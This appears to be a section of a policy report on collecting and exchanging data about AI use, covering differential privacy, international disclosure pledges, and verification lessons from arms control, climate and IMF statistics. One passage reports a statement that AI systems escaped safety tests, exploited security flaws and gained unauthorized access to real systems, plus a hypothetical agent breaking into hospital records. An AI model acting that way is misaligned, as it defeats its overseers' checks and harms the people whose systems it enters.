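A Laplace distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, so small errors are more likely than large ones. Δ is the most that one person can change the count. Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so a smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise.

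Suppose that 1,200 people in a city have asked a chatbot about addiction. One person can change that count by 1, so Δ is 1. If the office chooses an ε of 0.5, b is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, and the noise is smaller than 6 about 95% of the time. The published figure will probably be between 1,194 and 1,206, accurate enough for planning health services. In a village with three such people, the same noise could put the figure anywhere from −3 to 9, so a reader couldn't work out whether a particular neighbor was among them.

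Publishing more often weakens the protection, because the ε values of the releases add up. To keep the yearly total at 0.5 while publishing every week, the office would have to divide it among 52 releases. Each release would have a b of 104, and the noise could exceed 300. Token counts are even harder to protect, because one person running AI agents can change a total by billions. The office would have to cap the tokens it counted per person, which would leave out much of the heaviest use.

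Differential privacy protects people from readers of the statistics but not from the government that holds the original records. Protecting them from the government requires a law that keeps statistical data from being used for enforcement. If a US agency collects data under a promise of statistical confidentiality, the law forbids it to use the data for non-statistical purposes, and employees who disclose the data can go to prison for up to five years. In the EU, the GDPR's recitals state that statistical results should not support decisions about a particular person. Under such rules, police who suspected someone of fraud couldn't search the statistical office's data and would need a court order to get that person's account data from the AI company.

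A later parliament could repeal such a rule, as the wartime census showed. The office should therefore delete identifiable records as soon as it has checked its totals, and archive only the totals, questionnaires and software. To compare old and new detectors, it could also keep a small set of texts whose authors have agreed to permanent storage.

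## International commitments to publish or exchange AI data

A national monitoring body can question companies under its country's jurisdiction, but much of the information it wants is in other countries. Governments can ask each other for this information or ask companies to publish it. Governments have made or proposed several such arrangements. None is a treaty, and only the one from New Delhi includes a commitment to provide usage data.

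| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they disclose | When | Who receives or checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | At least 11 AI developers | Anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use AI | By the next AI summit, in 2027 | The public; no checker announced |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework, since February 2025 | Any organization that develops, provides or deploys advanced AI | Written answers about how it manages risks | At any time | The OECD publishes and analyzes the answers |
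| Call by 21 countries and the European Commission, September 2026 | Nobody yet | Reports of serious safety incidents | No date set | Governments; possibly a new international body |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten governments | Weak points in the AI supply chain | Through working groups | The other partner governments |

### The New Delhi pledge

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on February 19, 2026, at an international AI summit hosted by India, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced two commitments but read out four, because he split the one about languages into three. In that commitment, companies promise to improve how they test AI systems in different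 languages and cultures.

The other promise is that companies will publish statistics based on anonymized and aggregated usage data, either directly or through international collaborations, according to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026). The purpose is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Vaishnaw named jobs, skills and economic change as the subjects.

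According to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, companies are to publish their findings by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework.

Accounts differ on how many companies signed. The Asia Group names 11: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Vaishnaw called 12 leaders to the stage. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 13. None of the 11 named developers is Chinese. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that China was almost entirely absent from the summit, which fell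 in the week of the Chinese New Year.

Governments made no such promise. They endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists as a separate document. By the end of April, 92 countries had endorsed it, including the United States and China, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration sets up two schemes for sharing other kinds of information. One collects examples of successful AI projects that other countries could copy, and the other pools tools and tests for making AI reliable.

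### How much the pledge requires

A company could keep the New Delhi promise while revealing very little. A signatory that published only a list of its ten most popular tasks could reasonably argue that it had published an aggregated finding. In its guidance on documenting AI's effects, Partnership on AI suggests that companies share far more, including usage by country, sector and purpose, total chat time, and information about the applications that other firms build on their models.

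Percentages alone would also be hard to combine. Suppose one company reports that 30% of its messages are about work and another reports 60%. If both handle the same number of messages, the combined share is 45%. If the first handles nine times as many, it is 33%. A labor ministry that doesn't know how many messages each company handles can't calculate the combined share.

The signatories would also need to agree on who reports use that involves two of them. For example, Anthropic's published figures leave out a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon could count the bank's tokens, but it might think Anthropic should report them. If Anthropic obtained the total from Amazon and both published it, anyone adding up their figures would count those tokens twice.

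Digital Watch says the announcement left open, among other questions, how the data would be collected and how the pledge would be overseen. The pledge depends on the companies' concern for their reputations, as does the White House commitment that several of them made in September.

Reactions at the summit were mixed. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said the official outcome left out many risks that delegates had discussed in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control. The data could leave out risks too, since a company could describe AI's effect on jobs in great detail without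 disclosing how many accounts it had closed for fraud.

### What companies have published since

Anthropic has linked its publications to the New Delhi pledge most explicitly. In its list of voluntary commitments, last updated July 23, 2026, it counts its economic research toward the pledge, including the six Economic Index reports it had published by then and the datasets behind them. However, the series began in February 2025, a year before the summit, so Anthropic would probably have continued it anyway. The company counts the same research toward the Hiroshima Process's code of conduct and a business pledge from Seoul, and it acknowledges that its commitments overlap considerably.

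OpenAI's Signals releases and the adoption estimates from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute also match what the pledge describes, since both draw on aggregated usage data. Signatories have until the Geneva summit to publish, so those that have released nothing yet have not broken the pledge. The pledge will have made a difference if companies release data they would otherwise have withheld. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could add the most, because they run AI for businesses whose use is missing from most chatbot statistics. Even a yearly total of the tokens each cloud processed, broken down by customer industry, would help a government more than another ranking of popular chatbot topics.

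### The Hiroshima Process reports

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and produced a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to track who follows the code. The OECD tested a reporting framework in mid-2024 and launched it on February 7, 2025. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

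Organizations voluntarily fill in a standard form, and anyone can read their answers on the OECD's website. Brookings describes the OECD as the framework's administrator, which receives, publishes and analyzes the reports. The OECD can't inspect a company's records to check its answers. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists peer learning as one of the framework's aims, and an honest description may be enough for that purpose. For example, a small developer can see how a larger one tests its models and copy the parts it can afford.

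The form's topics include how an organization identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, but it has no section on how many people use a product or what they use it for. A company can explain how it detects misuse without reporting how many cases it found last year. The reports therefore show how companies say they manage AI, but they are a poor substitute for usage data. Companies that use the framework to report on the New Delhi pledge will be adding usage findings to a form that wasn't designed to collect them.

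The OECD has since released Version 2.0 of the framework, which is also open to organizations that deploy AI systems made by others. This could bring in participants that know more about how AI is used, such as hospital groups that know which departments use a system and for which patients. Organizations can submit reports at any time, and the OECD's next analysis will cover those received by September 1, 2026.

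### National AI institutes and the United Nations

Governments also exchange information through their AI institutes. At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration about the risks of advanced AI, and several of them then founded institutes to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments called for an international network of these institutes. According to Singh and colleagues, the institutes at first focused on managing risks and used the network and bilateral data-sharing arrangements to coordinate how they measured safety.

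Singh and colleagues find that the institutes now put more effort into technical standards and testing for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

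Despite the new name, the members measure models rather than how people use them. They can compare methods for testing whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but such tests don't show how many people have tried to use one that way. An institute that tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement may also not be allowed to share the results with a foreign partner.

The UN's arrangements include more countries but go into less detail. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a forum for governments. The panel summarizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It can't require companies to provide data, so it has to assess AI use from surveys, academic studies and whatever companies publish.

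The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reports that Roberto Viola, who spoke for the EU, called it the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance. Heads of government, companies and researchers took part (Chronicle.lu, 2026). Participating countries don't have to disclose anything, but the dialogue includes many that have no AI institute or G7 seat and whose citizens use chatbots run by foreign companies.

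### The September 2026 call for incident reports and verification

On September 22, 2026, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, among the signatories. Others include the leaders of Norway, Finland, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorized access to real systems.

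The leaders want mandatory testing before a company releases an advanced model, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They ask UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI abilities pass agreed thresholds.

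Shared incident reports would be useful even in small numbers. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records in Norway, a quick report could help hospitals in Singapore fix the same vulnerability. But governments would need usage data to compare how safe AI is in different countries. Suppose one country reports 40 incidents in a year in which its people used 80 trillion tokens, and another reports 10 incidents in a year in which its people used 10 trillion. If both reported incidents equally carefully, the second country had one incident per trillion tokens, twice the rate of the first, despite reporting fewer incidents.

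The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. According to Nolan, the United States and China together account for roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A body that verified compliance only in the other countries would therefore not cover most of the world's largest AI data centers. The signatories could still exchange reports of incidents on their own territory, wherever the computers involved were located.

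### What the San Francisco Declaration covers

In November 2026, the United States and its partners signed a separate agreement in San Francisco on the supply chains behind AI. It is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that nine governments had joined: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The US State Department's list, as given in Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a Russian state news report, adds Singapore. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also reports ten signatories.

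The declaration covers materials, components, software, technical knowledge and production methods. According to Sputnik, it also covers ports, transport networks, communications, energy supplies and the digital platforms that manage them. The partners will identify infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate its protection, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Financial Times. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said the declaration would make it easier to exchange information about parts of the supply chain that depend on too few suppliers.

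A government might tell its partners that one port handles most of its chip exports, or that a single factory makes a part its data centers need. It would have good reason to tell only them, because a public list of such weak points would help an attacker. This information would not show who uses AI or for what. Customs records are the closest link to monitoring, because partners that also shared details of chip shipments could trace some of the smuggled chips that each country's own records miss.

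Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the partners plan five working groups and that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join the following week. On November 24, Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted ten signatories. As the article's title suggests, the Chinese newspaper regards the declaration as a political move against cooperation.

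### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most AI computing capacity, have held talks about AI but have not arranged to exchange data on it. Their officials held a first round of formal talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers conduct and does not require either country to publish anything.

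Relations have since become more difficult. At their July 2026 talks in Chengdu, American officials raised the alleged copying of US models but got no firm commitments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing published that month, describes the two countries as moving further apart. The San Francisco Declaration came later, shortly before President Trump was due to meet Xi.

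The copying dispute also gives American companies a reason not to share detailed usage data with China, because account records would show the accused companies how investigators had linked their accounts. National totals, such as China's daily token count, would reveal much less.

### Why governments disclose or refuse

A government may publish data because it makes the country look good. China's token count, for example, shows rapid growth, and a country near the top of an adoption ranking can use its position to attract investors. Governments may also share data to get something in return. A small country that reports its AI incidents could learn about hundreds of others it would otherwise never have heard of, especially if most of its AI comes from abroad.

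Other figures are risky to share. Suppose a health ministry finds that one foreign company handles 80% of its hospitals' AI requests. If the ministry tells its allies, they can check whether an outage would hit all their hospitals at once. But if the company learns the figure, it will know how hard it would be to replace and can ask for more money when the contract is renewed. Data on computing capacity is even more sensitive, since it can help a rival country decide which chips to restrict.

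A government may not have the data a partner wants. The United States, for example, doesn't yet have a mandatory survey of data centers' electricity use, so it couldn't share such figures. Where a statistics office has promised companies confidentiality, it can usually give foreign governments only totals.

Governments also disagree about whether there should be international rules at all. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, as Perrigo reported. He wants other countries to build their own AI capabilities on top of American technology. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica event in Washington, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the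 participating governments say they want "an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation".

India also prefers voluntary commitments, partly because more countries will accept them. The summits offer some support for this view. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, which 28 countries endorsed. The 2025 Paris statement had six references and was endorsed by 58 countries, and the New Delhi Declaration had none and was endorsed by 92. However, the Seoul declaration had 14 references and only about ten countries endorsed it, so the number of safety references can't fully explain the level of support. The UK refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text did too little about threats to national security.

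The Dutch government argues in its AI strategy that countries need international agreements to manage risks such as the misuse of advanced models, according to NL Digital Government. The case for binding rules is particularly strong for usage data, because companies can leave embarrassing figures out of voluntary reports.

Some countries belong to both camps. Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore are all members of Pax Silica, and their leaders also signed the September call for mandatory testing. They evidently see no contradiction between working with the United States to secure chips and supporting rules that it opposes.

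Anton Leicht, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that such countries can achieve much. He told Perrigo that the most advanced AI comes almost entirely from the United States, with a little from China, so other countries have no leverage to force a global discussion. This is a serious objection to any plan for controlling how companies develop AI, but a weaker one for usage data, because AI companies want customers in Germany, Canada and Australia. Those governments could require companies that serve their residents to report the same figures in the same format, and then exchange the totals without waiting for the United States or China.

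The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, Stanciuc reports. All six powers that didn't sign the September call are G20 members. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could keep any duty to disclose data out of the final text.

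## How declarations and outside observation work together in other fields

If G20 members agreed to disclose AI data, each government would still want to know whether the others were telling the truth. States already face this problem in arms control, climate policy and economic statistics. In all three fields, governments report on themselves, while satellites, sensors or independent analysts provide evidence from outside.

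### Counting missiles from space

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspections. Each side had to check the other with its own national technical means, chiefly satellites, so both agreements banned interfering with those means or using deliberate concealment to impede them.

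In Article XII of the ABM Treaty (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. The Interim Agreement (text from the Aerospace Corporation, 2021) contains the same promises. Neither agreement required either side to change its current construction or assembly practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore keep the roof, but neither side could put up a new one to hide missile silos.

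*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists jamming satellites and draping nets over mobile missiles among the acts that non-interference rules forbid. Governments accept these rules readily. The chief US negotiator of New START, a 2010 treaty, recalled that non-interference was one of the first and easiest points to settle. Each side gives up little, since it only has to leave the other's satellites alone, and both want to keep their own.

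Satellites could show what the other side had built, but not always why. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, and didn't admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. The two countries had a joint commission for such disputes, which NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, describes as handling "ambiguous situations". The commission could hear the American complaint, but it had no power to send inspectors into the building.

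### What START added

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The 1991 START treaty added declarations and inspections to satellite monitoring. Each side told the other the number, types and locations of its missiles and bombers, and inspectors then visited a limited number of sites each year.

Baker explains that detailed declarations make a government's lies easier to expose. If Russia declared only its total number of missiles, another country would have to know about many of its bases to disprove the figure. But if it declared the number at each base, a visit to one base could show that the declaration was false.

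Random visits make this more effective. Suppose a country declares 50 bases and gives false numbers for five of them. Inspectors who visit ten bases chosen at random have about a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the five, provided the country can't predict which bases they will visit and doesn't have time to move missiles before they arrive.

Much of the inspectors' work was counting missiles and measuring them with tape measures, while escorts from the host country watched to make sure they weren't spying. Some rules also made satellites more useful. Different types of missile had to look different, and at times each side had to open roofs so that satellites could see what was underneath. START also allowed each side to encrypt or hide the data that a missile transmits during a test flight no more than 11 times a year. Those data helped the other side work out how many warheads a type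 of missile could carry.

Under START and an earlier treaty, as many as 30 foreign monitors lived near each of three missile assembly plants and checked any outgoing vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned missile. They didn't enter the plants, so the owners could protect most of their secrets.

These arrangements depend on both governments continuing to take part. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it stopped sending data, but American satellites could keep photographing its silos. Outside observation provides less detail than a data exchange but is harder for the other side to end.

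### Syria's undeclared reactor

Nuclear safeguards add international inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. Its inspectors check these declarations by weighing containers and taking samples, and they use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved material between visits.

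Governments also have to give the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility. The agency compares the plans with satellite images and with what inspectors see on site, during and after construction. If an image shows a building that isn't on the plan, inspectors know to ask about it before they travel. Accurate plans also help them decide where to put cameras and which exits to watch.

For a long time, this system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed the program, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, including sites the country hasn't declared. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for particles of nuclear material. National intelligence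 agencies can tip off the IAEA about a suspicious site, but they don't have to.

Syria is a case of a missing declaration. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. Syria had declared no reactor there and said the building was a military site with no nuclear purpose. Syria then cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. Inspectors who visited in June 2008 found uranium particles that didn't match Syria's declared stocks, and Syria didn't let them return for years.

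The IAEA also compared Syria's explanations with trade documents. According to its report, which Baker quotes, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield people from radiation, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency also stopped the deliveries after the bombing, which would be odd if hospitals had needed the barite. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Outside evidence had raised the suspicion, and investigators could then test Syria's own statements.

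Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems missed some violations. This is encouraging, but a successful deception wouldn't appear in the record, and there are too few known attempts to calculate a detection rate.

Arms control worked because the objects it restricts are scarce and physically distinctive. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and a missile silo stays in one place for decades. A large data center can also be observed from outside, since satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. But a chatbot's answer leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample, and the company that holds the record may delete it after 30 days.

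### Emissions reports and independent estimates

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments report their greenhouse gas emissions to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), normally every two years since 2024. Most of the figures are calculations, not measurements:

emissions = activity × emission factor

A country that burns 10 million tons of coal multiplies that amount by an emission factor of 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of coal and reports 24 million tons. This method works well for carbon dioxide because the carbon content of fuel is well known, but it works badly for methane leaks from oil and gas equipment. An emission factor describes average equipment, while a large share of the leaked methane can come from a few broken valves or unlit flares.

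Some governments also report rarely. Iran and Algeria last submitted reports to the UNFCCC in 2000, and Qatar in 2007, according to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025). Climate TRACE, a coalition cofounded by former US Vice President Al Gore, estimates emissions by combining satellite data, other public data and machine learning, rather than relying on governments' reports alone. It publishes monthly figures with a two-month delay, and its estimates for individual facilities cover 74% of human-caused emissions.

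Outside estimates of emissions can be much higher than the figures countries report. In 2022, Climate TRACE estimated that oil and gas emissions in countries that must report regularly were up to three times the reported level, according to a news agency story carried by ThePrint. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's energy-related methane emissions are about 80% higher than countries report, as quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*.

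A gap between reported and estimated emissions doesn't necessarily mean that a government lied. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) cites research by the energy think tank Ember, which found that governments had not reported 89% of the methane that coal mines emitted in 2023. Ember attributes this gap of about 31 million tons to infrequent reporting. The IEA's estimates are closest to the official ones in Europe, where countries report regularly and some companies measure their emissions.

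### When the outside estimate is wrong

Independent estimates also contain errors. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* compared Climate TRACE's estimates for 2019 with those in Vulcan, a detailed US database. For the 65 power plants where Climate TRACE had used AI, its estimates were on average only 1.1% lower than Vulcan's. For the other 1,726, they were 50% lower on average, and fewer than one in ten came within 20% of Vulcan's figure. The estimates for the 65 plants also had large errors, with a standard deviation of 46%, but the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in the average.

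The main cause was that Climate TRACE had assumed plants ran at the national average rate. Suppose the average plant produces 45% of what it could at full power all year. The estimate would be 44% too low for a plant that really runs at 80%, and four and a half times the true figure for one that runs at 10% because it operates only when demand is high. Analysts face the same problem when they try to infer AI use from a data center's capacity.

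A later dispute shows why outside estimates need outside checks too. In May 2026, researchers led by Kevin Gurney, whose laboratory produces Vulcan, reported that Climate TRACE's figures for vehicles in 260 US cities were 70% too low on average (Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE*). Climate TRACE (2026) replied that the researchers had used data from two months in 2025 when a bug affected its city figures, and that the average difference was now 6% to 7%. If so, the criticism was right about the old data but out of date. Anyone can check the reply, because Climate TRACE publishes its past data and a log of changes. A government that relied on a secret estimate might never learn of a similar bug.

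### Methane alerts

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellites more directly. Through its Methane Alert and Response System, it tells governments and companies about large methane leaks so that they can fix them. Software searches data from more than 30 satellite instruments for plumes, and analysts check every detection before sending an alert, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). For oil and gas sites, UNEP aims to send the alert within 15 days of the satellite's observation.

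Few of UNEP's alerts about leaking sites get a response. According to New Energy World, the response rate is the share of sites with an alert in the past 12 months for which UNEP has received a response. The rate rose from 1% to 12% in a year, according to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks*, and was 13% when UNEP (2026) reported in June. UNEP wants countries to reach 80% by 2030, and only ten had done so at the time of its report. A response means that someone has investigated and sent back information, but they may not have repaired the leak.

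The share of leaks that owners fix is much smaller. In *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (2026), Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, who work on the system, counted alerts for more than 1,500 oil and gas sites, feedback on more than 170 and lasting fixes at nearly 25, or under 2% of the sites. By November 2026, the number of major sources fixed had risen to 46 in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). That is only about 3%, even if the number of sites with alerts has not grown since the earlier count.

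Governments and companies did not necessarily ignore the other 97%. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues found from the feedback they received that most plumes came from short, permitted events, such as planned maintenance or an emergency release. Some repairs also take years. However, this explanation comes from the operators who answered, and those who stay silent may have worse reasons. UNEP's figures suggest that some countries lack the technical means to respond.

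Repairing even a few leaks can make a large difference. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. The short-term climate benefit was equal to taking half a million cars off the road each year.

Satellite monitoring also depends on the companies' measurements, because satellites detect large plumes more reliably than small leaks and can't show what caused them. UNEP runs a voluntary partnership in which oil and gas companies measure and report their methane. Its latest report draws on data for 43% of world production, and UNEP considers methane measurement for more than half of production not credible (RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026)). A company can use satellite data to locate a leak, then tell UNEP whether a valve failed and when it will be fixed.

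When methane alerts work, it is because a plume leads investigators to a particular site whose owner can stop the leak. Detecting AI use doesn't lead to a source in the same way. A detector may find that a quarter of the complaints sent to an agency contain AI-written text, but this won't identify the data center that produced the text or the person who asked for it. The low response rate to methane alerts also suggests that better detection would achieve little for an AI monitoring body if nobody had to act on the results.

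### The IMF's data standards

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) created its data standards after a financial crisis in Mexico. Before Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994, the central bank published its foreign currency reserves only a few times a year, so many investors didn't realize how little it had left. In 1996, the IMF introduced the Special Data Dissemination Standard for countries that borrow on international markets or want to.

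Joining the IMF's data standard is voluntary, but members commit to rules on which data they must publish, how often and how soon. For instance, they must publish each month's consumer prices within a month and each month's reserves within a week. They must also announce release dates in advance, give the figures to everyone at the same time, describe their methods on a public IMF website and disclose which officials see the numbers early. The IMF monitors whether members publish on time. In 1997 it set up a less demanding system for countries with weaker statistics.

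Good definitions turned out to matter as much as prompt publication. Thailand joined the IMF's data standard in 1996 and appeared to have ample reserves in early 1997. But its central bank had promised much of the money in forward contracts, which are agreements to deliver currency at a later date, and the headline figure didn't subtract them. In August 1997, after it had stopped defending its currency, the bank disclosed more than $23 billion of these commitments. In 1999, the IMF tightened the standard so that members also have to report commitments that could drain their reserves. Few governments had disclosed such contracts before, so the rule changed what they publish.

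The evidence on borrowing costs is favorable but less certain. The usual measure is the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower such as the US Treasury. IMF economist John Cady found in *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?* (2005) that joining the standard reduced spreads on new government bonds by nearly 20%. In *Does Transparency Pay?* (2018), Sangyup Choi and Yuko Hashimoto estimated a 15% reduction in the year after countries joined one of the IMF's data programs. For a government that pays a spread of three percentage points, a 15% reduction is 0.45 points, or $4.5 million a year on a $1 billion bond.

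Such studies can't easily separate the effect of joining from the effect of being the kind of government that joins. A finance ministry that improves its statistics may also be cutting its deficit, which lenders would reward anyway. Choi and Hashimoto tried to account for other reforms, but governments chose when to join, so some of the benefit may still have other causes. The IMF, which employed Cady and Hashimoto, also has an interest in showing that its standards are beneficial.

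The standard does much less to ensure that the figures are accurate. Argentina had belonged to it since 1996, but in 2007 the government took control of the statistics office's price index, and official inflation soon fell well below what shoppers were experiencing. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), by the economist Alberto Cavallo, used software to collect prices from supermarket websites every day. It found that inflation in the online prices was nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. The same method came close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, which made it an unlikely cause of the gap in Argentina. The IMF censured Argentina in February 2013 for failing to correct its data and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

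Satellites provide a rougher check on economic growth. Countries usually get brighter at night as their economies grow. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compared growth in night lights with official GDP growth, and found that autocracies reported about 35% more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. On that estimate, an autocracy that reports 4% growth has really grown by about 3%. The comparison can reveal a pattern across many countries, but it can't show that one country's figure for one year is false, because lighting also depends on things like energy prices and the mix of industries.

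The IMF's standards worked as far as they did because every member reports the same statistics on a known date, and lenders read them before setting interest rates. Statistical offices could likewise agree on how to count AI tokens and users and publish the figures every quarter. But countries would face little financial pressure to disclose them, since no lender charges a country more for hiding how many tokens its hospitals use. Outsiders would also find the figures harder to check than Argentina's inflation. Cavallo could read prices that supermarkets had posted publicly, but outsiders can't see the queries a hospital sends to a model through a private connection.

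## What agreements could add to unilateral collection of AI data

The company that runs a model can count the queries a hospital sends to it, and the company's own government can require it to report the count. If governments exchanged these counts, each would learn about AI use that its own methods miss. The table lists the main gaps in what one government can collect and agreement terms that could help fill them.

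| Gap | What a government can learn alone | Term that could help | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people use AI for | Rough shares from surveys and donated conversations | Common definitions of tasks, and exchanged statistics | How much use is misuse. No term could settle this, because an honest user and a fraudster can send the same request |
| Business use | Spending, and whatever firms report in surveys | Token totals by customer industry, counted the same way everywhere | What the customers of resellers do |
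| Use hosted abroad | Visits to foreign chatbot websites | Totals that hosts break down by the customer's country | Users whose location the host doesn't know |
| Models used only inside companies | Insider reports and the size of data centers | Site declarations that separate customers' use from the company's own, backed by inspections | Use at sites that nobody declares |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | Firms' answers to surveys | Declarations and inspections for large sites. No term could cover small ones | Nearly all small-scale use |

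### Exchanging totals

The easiest gap for agreements to fill is data on AI use hosted abroad, because hosts bill their customers and so usually know which country those customers are in. If Danish hospitals buy 30 billion tokens a month from American hosts and 10 billion from a French one, the United States and France could send Denmark those totals without naming any hospital. The duty to report should depend on where the billing records are held rather than where the data center is, since the data center may be in a third country.

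Governments could also check reports from both sides against each other, as trade statisticians do with one country's exports and another's imports. If hosts report selling 40 billion tokens to Danish hospitals and the hospitals report buying 25 billion, the discrepancy needs explaining. Common definitions would rule out one simple explanation, that one side counted only the text that models produced.

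Internal use is harder to verify because no customer has records that could confirm the company's figure. A government would need some way to check what happens inside the data center.

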